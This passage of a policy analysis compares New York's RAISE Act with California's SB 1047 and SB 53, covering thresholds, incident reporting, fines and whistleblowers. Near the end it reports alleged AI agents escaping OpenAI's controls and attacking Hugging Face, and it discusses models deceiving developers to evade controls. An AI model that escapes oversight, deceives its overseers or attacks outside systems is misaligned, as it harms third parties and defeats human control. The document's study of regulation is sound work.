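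The legislature sent RAISE to Hochul on 9 December, six months after passing it. She then had ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. She replaced the whole text with SB 53, almost word for word. One of Lapowsky's sources described her message as "Take it or leave it". The sources also said she had gone further than New York's own technology lobby, Tech:NYC, which had preferred some of the original language.

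One anonymous source in Lapowsky's article saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill. The largest developers already had to obey SB 53 in California, so an identical law would mainly have allowed a second attorney general to punish them. The article also reports an anonymous source's worry that SB 53, which was meant as a minimum, would become the most that any state could require.

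At first neither Hochul nor the legislators would compromise. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the legislators then accepted her text as the base and negotiated some of their own provisions back into it. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December.

| | Passed in June | Hochul's rewrite | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as the rewrite |
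| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What triggers a report | Evidence of increased risk | A confirmed incident | A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state office | No | No | Yes |

The sponsors also restored two small wording requirements. Developers must describe their safety plans "in detail" and explain how they handle each risk rather than how they approach it. A company can describe its approach without committing to much, so the change should make vague plans easier to challenge.

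The new office, within the Department of Financial Services, is a more substantial gain. It can make rules, including new reporting requirements, and developers pay for it. The amendment, which the New York State Senate published as bill S. 8828, also requires large developers to register with the office every two years and, if privately held, to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them. The office was one of the main things RAISE's sponsors won, although the parents had assured Hochul that the bill would create no new bureaucracy.

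Replacing the original text with California's had some advantages for safety. The harm threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50, and smaller frontier developers now have to publish basic information and report incidents. But the section on fines mentions only large developers. A company with a very powerful model and no revenue would therefore have to report an incident, but would not face those fines for failing to do so.

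Hochul wrote in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Her objection was close to NetChoice's complaint about vague standards, and the release ban was the clearest example of a vague standard. But vagueness doesn't explain the smaller fines or the revenue test, because a $30 million fine is as specific as a $3 million one, and a company's spending on training is as definite as its revenue.

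### Victory or defeat?

Bores said the deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. His claim was reasonable given RAISE's faster reporting, new office and higher fines for repeat violations, although RAISE lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) credits the final terms to negotiations between Hochul and the two sponsors, and neither Axios nor City & State mentions Encode in its account of the bargaining.

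The law is much weaker than the bill that passed in June. City & State called it "watered down", and Berman and Oberfield wrote that the amendments had considerably reduced its reach. The harshest judgements, such as the comparison with a veto, were about Hochul's first rewrite and don't apply fully to the deal. But the legislators never won back the release ban, the only rule that could have directly stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model.

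The industry was fairly satisfied. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments but still complained about a regulatory patchwork. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) called the remaining differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful" and thought their convergence was more important. That is a fair description of the text, but the office can make rules, so the two laws could diverge.

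Encode lists RAISE among its wins as the nation's "second landmark AI law" and mentions the 72-hour deadline, but not what the bill lost. Revanur was more candid with Qureshi (2026) in May. She credited the laws' sponsors, called the laws "first steps", and acknowledged that many companies were already writing safety plans voluntarily. She saw the real gain as states building the capacity to regulate AI, so that they could act quickly if the federal government did not. This argument suits New York's law better than a defence of its safety plans would, because the new office is its main addition to what California already required.

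### From the deal to the law

Legislators introduced the agreed chapter amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the June text and replaced it with the negotiated version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that the new office made the hire in September. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, and large developers could begin registering, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). By then, a proposal for a second RAISE Act was already public. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*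 (2026) describes a bill that would require independent audits, which were in the earliest draft of the first act, and might limit the computing power that AI companies can use.

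## How do the two laws differ from SB 1047, and what was given up?

SB 1047 would have made developers legally responsible for keeping dangerous models off the market. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing the danger and follow it. The table compares SB 1047 as passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) with the final texts of SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) and the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

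| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million of computing power to train | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOPs; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Safety framework | Required before training; must be good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Large developers describe how they "approach" each risk, and must comply | Large developers describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and must comply |
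| Bar on release | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No new protection |
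| Liability and fines | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Enforcing body | Attorney General, with a new Board of Frontier Models approving some rules | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney General, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
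| CalCompute | Yes, once funded | Yes, once funded | No |

### From preventing harm to publishing a plan

SB 1047 required developers to take "reasonable care" not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is a legal standard based on what a careful company would have done in the circumstances. Critical harm covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks and crimes.

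Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had been careful enough would have considered how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. A developer that fully followed a poor protocol could still have broken the law.

Under SB 53, that company would probably be within the law. A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its security, its response to incidents and the capabilities it would consider dangerous. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It breaks the law if it publishes nothing, misleads the public or departs from its own framework, but the act sets no minimum level of safety for the model itself. SB 1047's duty of care remains only as an idea in SB 53's opening findings, where the legislature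 says that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care". New York's legislators copied that finding.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about when fines apply. The percentage fines in SB 1047 applied only when a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a fine from a large developer as soon as it misses a report or breaks a promise in its framework. The fines are much smaller, though, and the act doesn't let the Attorney General seek damages or a court order to stop the conduct.

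SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, ask what they wanted it for, and be able to shut down their work. Neither enacted law has such a rule. Both also omit the Board of Frontier Models and the yearly regulations that would have updated the compute thresholds.

### One developer under four texts

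Consider a developer with $300 million in annual revenue that spends $200 million on computing power to train a model with 3×10^26 FLOPs.

SB 1047 would have covered it fully, since both the compute and the cost are above the thresholds and revenue would not have mattered. Before training, the developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against intruders and a way to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests. It could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have needed a yearly audit and a yearly compliance statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

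The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered the developer, because the developer's spending meets the bill's $100 million threshold (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). The developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, review it every year, keep its test results and refrain from releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. The bill would not have required an auditor or a shutdown capability.

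With revenue below $500 million, the same company is a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one, so it doesn't need a safety framework. When it releases the model, it must publish a report giving the company's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The report doesn't have to mention risk, but anything the company says about catastrophic risk must not be misleading. The company must also report critical safety incidents and must not retaliate against the employees SB 53 protects. The final RAISE Act imposes almost the same duties but has no whistleblower rule.

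Now suppose the developer discovers at noon on 1 March that it has lost control of the model, which has injured someone. If the incident also shows an increased risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 and the June bill required, the developer must report it under all four texts.

| | Deadline | Maximum fine for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Noon on 4 March | $20 million, then $60 million, if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
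| RAISE as passed in June 2025 | Noon on 4 March | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | 16 March, or noon on 2 March if someone is still in imminent danger | None under the act |
| RAISE as enacted | Noon on 4 March, or noon on 2 March if someone is still in imminent danger | None for failing to report |

If the model had escaped without hurting anyone, SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE would still have required a report, provided the escape demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the two enacted laws, a loss of control by itself is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A harmless escape could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

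### Can companies set their own bar?

An obvious criticism of both laws is that companies write the standards the state will judge them by. They may even have a reason to write weak ones, since a specific promise is easier for the Attorney General to enforce than a vague one. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

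In *RTFB*, his guide to the June version of RAISE, Mowshowitz noted that a company could have written a protocol saying it ran no tests, but the attorney general could then have sued because the protocol had to reduce the risk "appropriately". New York's final law requires a detailed plan but doesn't make a bad one illegal.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that nobody knows enough yet to set a fixed standard. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by trusting companies to design their own practices and giving the state the means to check them.

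This is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but it is less persuasive against SB 1047, which didn't do that either. Courts would have compared each developer's protocol with those of other developers, so the standard could have risen as the industry learned more. The stronger objection to SB 1047 was that it was vague, a complaint NetChoice later made about RAISE.

The laws also provide for less checking than the slogan "trust but verify" suggests. Phillips-Robins and Singer pointed out in February 2026 that neither law explains how officials should analyse the incident reports or risk assessments that companies send them. Without auditors, each state depends largely on what developers choose to write, on whistleblowers and on the skill of its own staff.

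### Who can blow the whistle?

SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, as well as engineers on other teams who discover a danger. The danger must also be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, so a fault that might kill 20 people would not qualify on its own. SB 1047 would have protected reports about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

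Existing California law narrows this gap because it already protects employees who report lawbreaking, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right for people outside the safety team. The governor's working group had worried about companies breaching their own safety policies. A large developer that does so now violates SB 53, so the older law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to suspect a breach and reports it. The remaining gap is for employees outside the safety team who report a serious danger that the company's safety policy allows.

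The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

New York has no equivalent. Phillips-Robins and Singer think this is probably because the state's general whistleblower laws may already apply.

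### What does a revenue test miss?

The developer with $300 million in revenue shows the problem with using revenue to decide who needs regulating. It can afford a $200 million training run, and its model could be as dangerous as one from a company ten times its size, but neither law requires it to have a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence, which has little or no revenue, could be in the same position. Both laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so the measure lags behind capability.

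California's legislators said in SB 53's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That aim is sensible, but the compute threshold already excludes most of them. A revenue test is easier to defend on practical grounds because it is simple to apply. Both laws also count the revenue of companies under common control, so a large corporation can't avoid the test by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary.

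By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. An investor-funded laboratory is well resourced in the ordinary sense, and a threshold based on spending would cover it. The legislature would still have to pass any change.

### Do the laws burden innovation?

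Some opponents object to state regulation of AI development whatever its content. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. It relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that prevents states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states. The paper contends that bills like those in California and New York risk violating this doctrine because their nationwide costs far outweigh their local benefits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put RAISE on a list of the ten worst state AI policies.

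Perault and Ramaswamy wrote on 2 September 2025, before Wiener's last amendments and while New York's bill still contained the release ban. The final laws are easier to comply with. A developer can satisfy the reporting rule with the model documentation it already publishes, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not covered. SB 53 also overrides local rules on the same subject adopted since 2025, so developers don't have to deal with each Californian city separately.

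Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that because the two laws are similar, developers had so far avoided the heavy extra burden that supporters of federal preemption predicted. Even the Trump administration seems to have lost some interest in SB 53. A leaked draft of the president's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws cited SB 53 as burdensome, but the published version did not mention it.

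The low cost is also a reason to doubt how much the laws add. A California Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 "very light-touch", and the legislature found that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. If the duties barely change what those companies do, they can't do much harm to innovation, but then most of their value lies in the incident reports and preventing the backsliding Anthropic had warned of.

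### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge the incident reports because the act exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about the reports every year, starting in January 2027.

In a November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They call SB 53 a "critical first step", but say California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also leave some basic questions open, including how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the rules should cover. Several of the people involved had a stake in the approach. Singer, the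 lead writer, and Cuéllar had both worked on the governor's expert report, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Their acknowledgement that the state may not be learning enough therefore carries more weight than their praise.

A serious incident in July 2026 showed some of the law's limits. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November, also accusing it of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

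In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. He says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but had ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping. By OpenAI's own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet tested these allegations.

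The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on violations of other statutes, however, so SB 53 may still be relevant. The older laws allow the court order Bonta wants, whereas SB 53 would give him only fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 could still apply if OpenAI broke commitments in its own framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. But without deaths or injuries, the attack would not count as a critical safety incident unless it caused damage on a catastrophic scale or involved the kind of deception the act describes.

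SB 1047's definition of a reportable incident fits these allegations better. It covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a developer's controls, if either demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. The release ban would have helped less, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation. A shutdown switch would also have been little use to a company that didn't know its agents had escaped.

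### The ideas that came back

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This matches what happened to SB 1047 and the June version of RAISE, though some of the ideas lost from those bills have returned.

Illinois's SB 315, which Encode backed, includes third-party audits. Newsom took up independent verification and shutdown again in a September 2026 order, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, which included audits and a shutdown requirement. If Bonta's account is right, the Hugging Face attack strengthens the case for audits. He alleges that OpenAI's internal controls did not work as the company had told the public, and SB 1047 would have required auditors to assess such controls every year.
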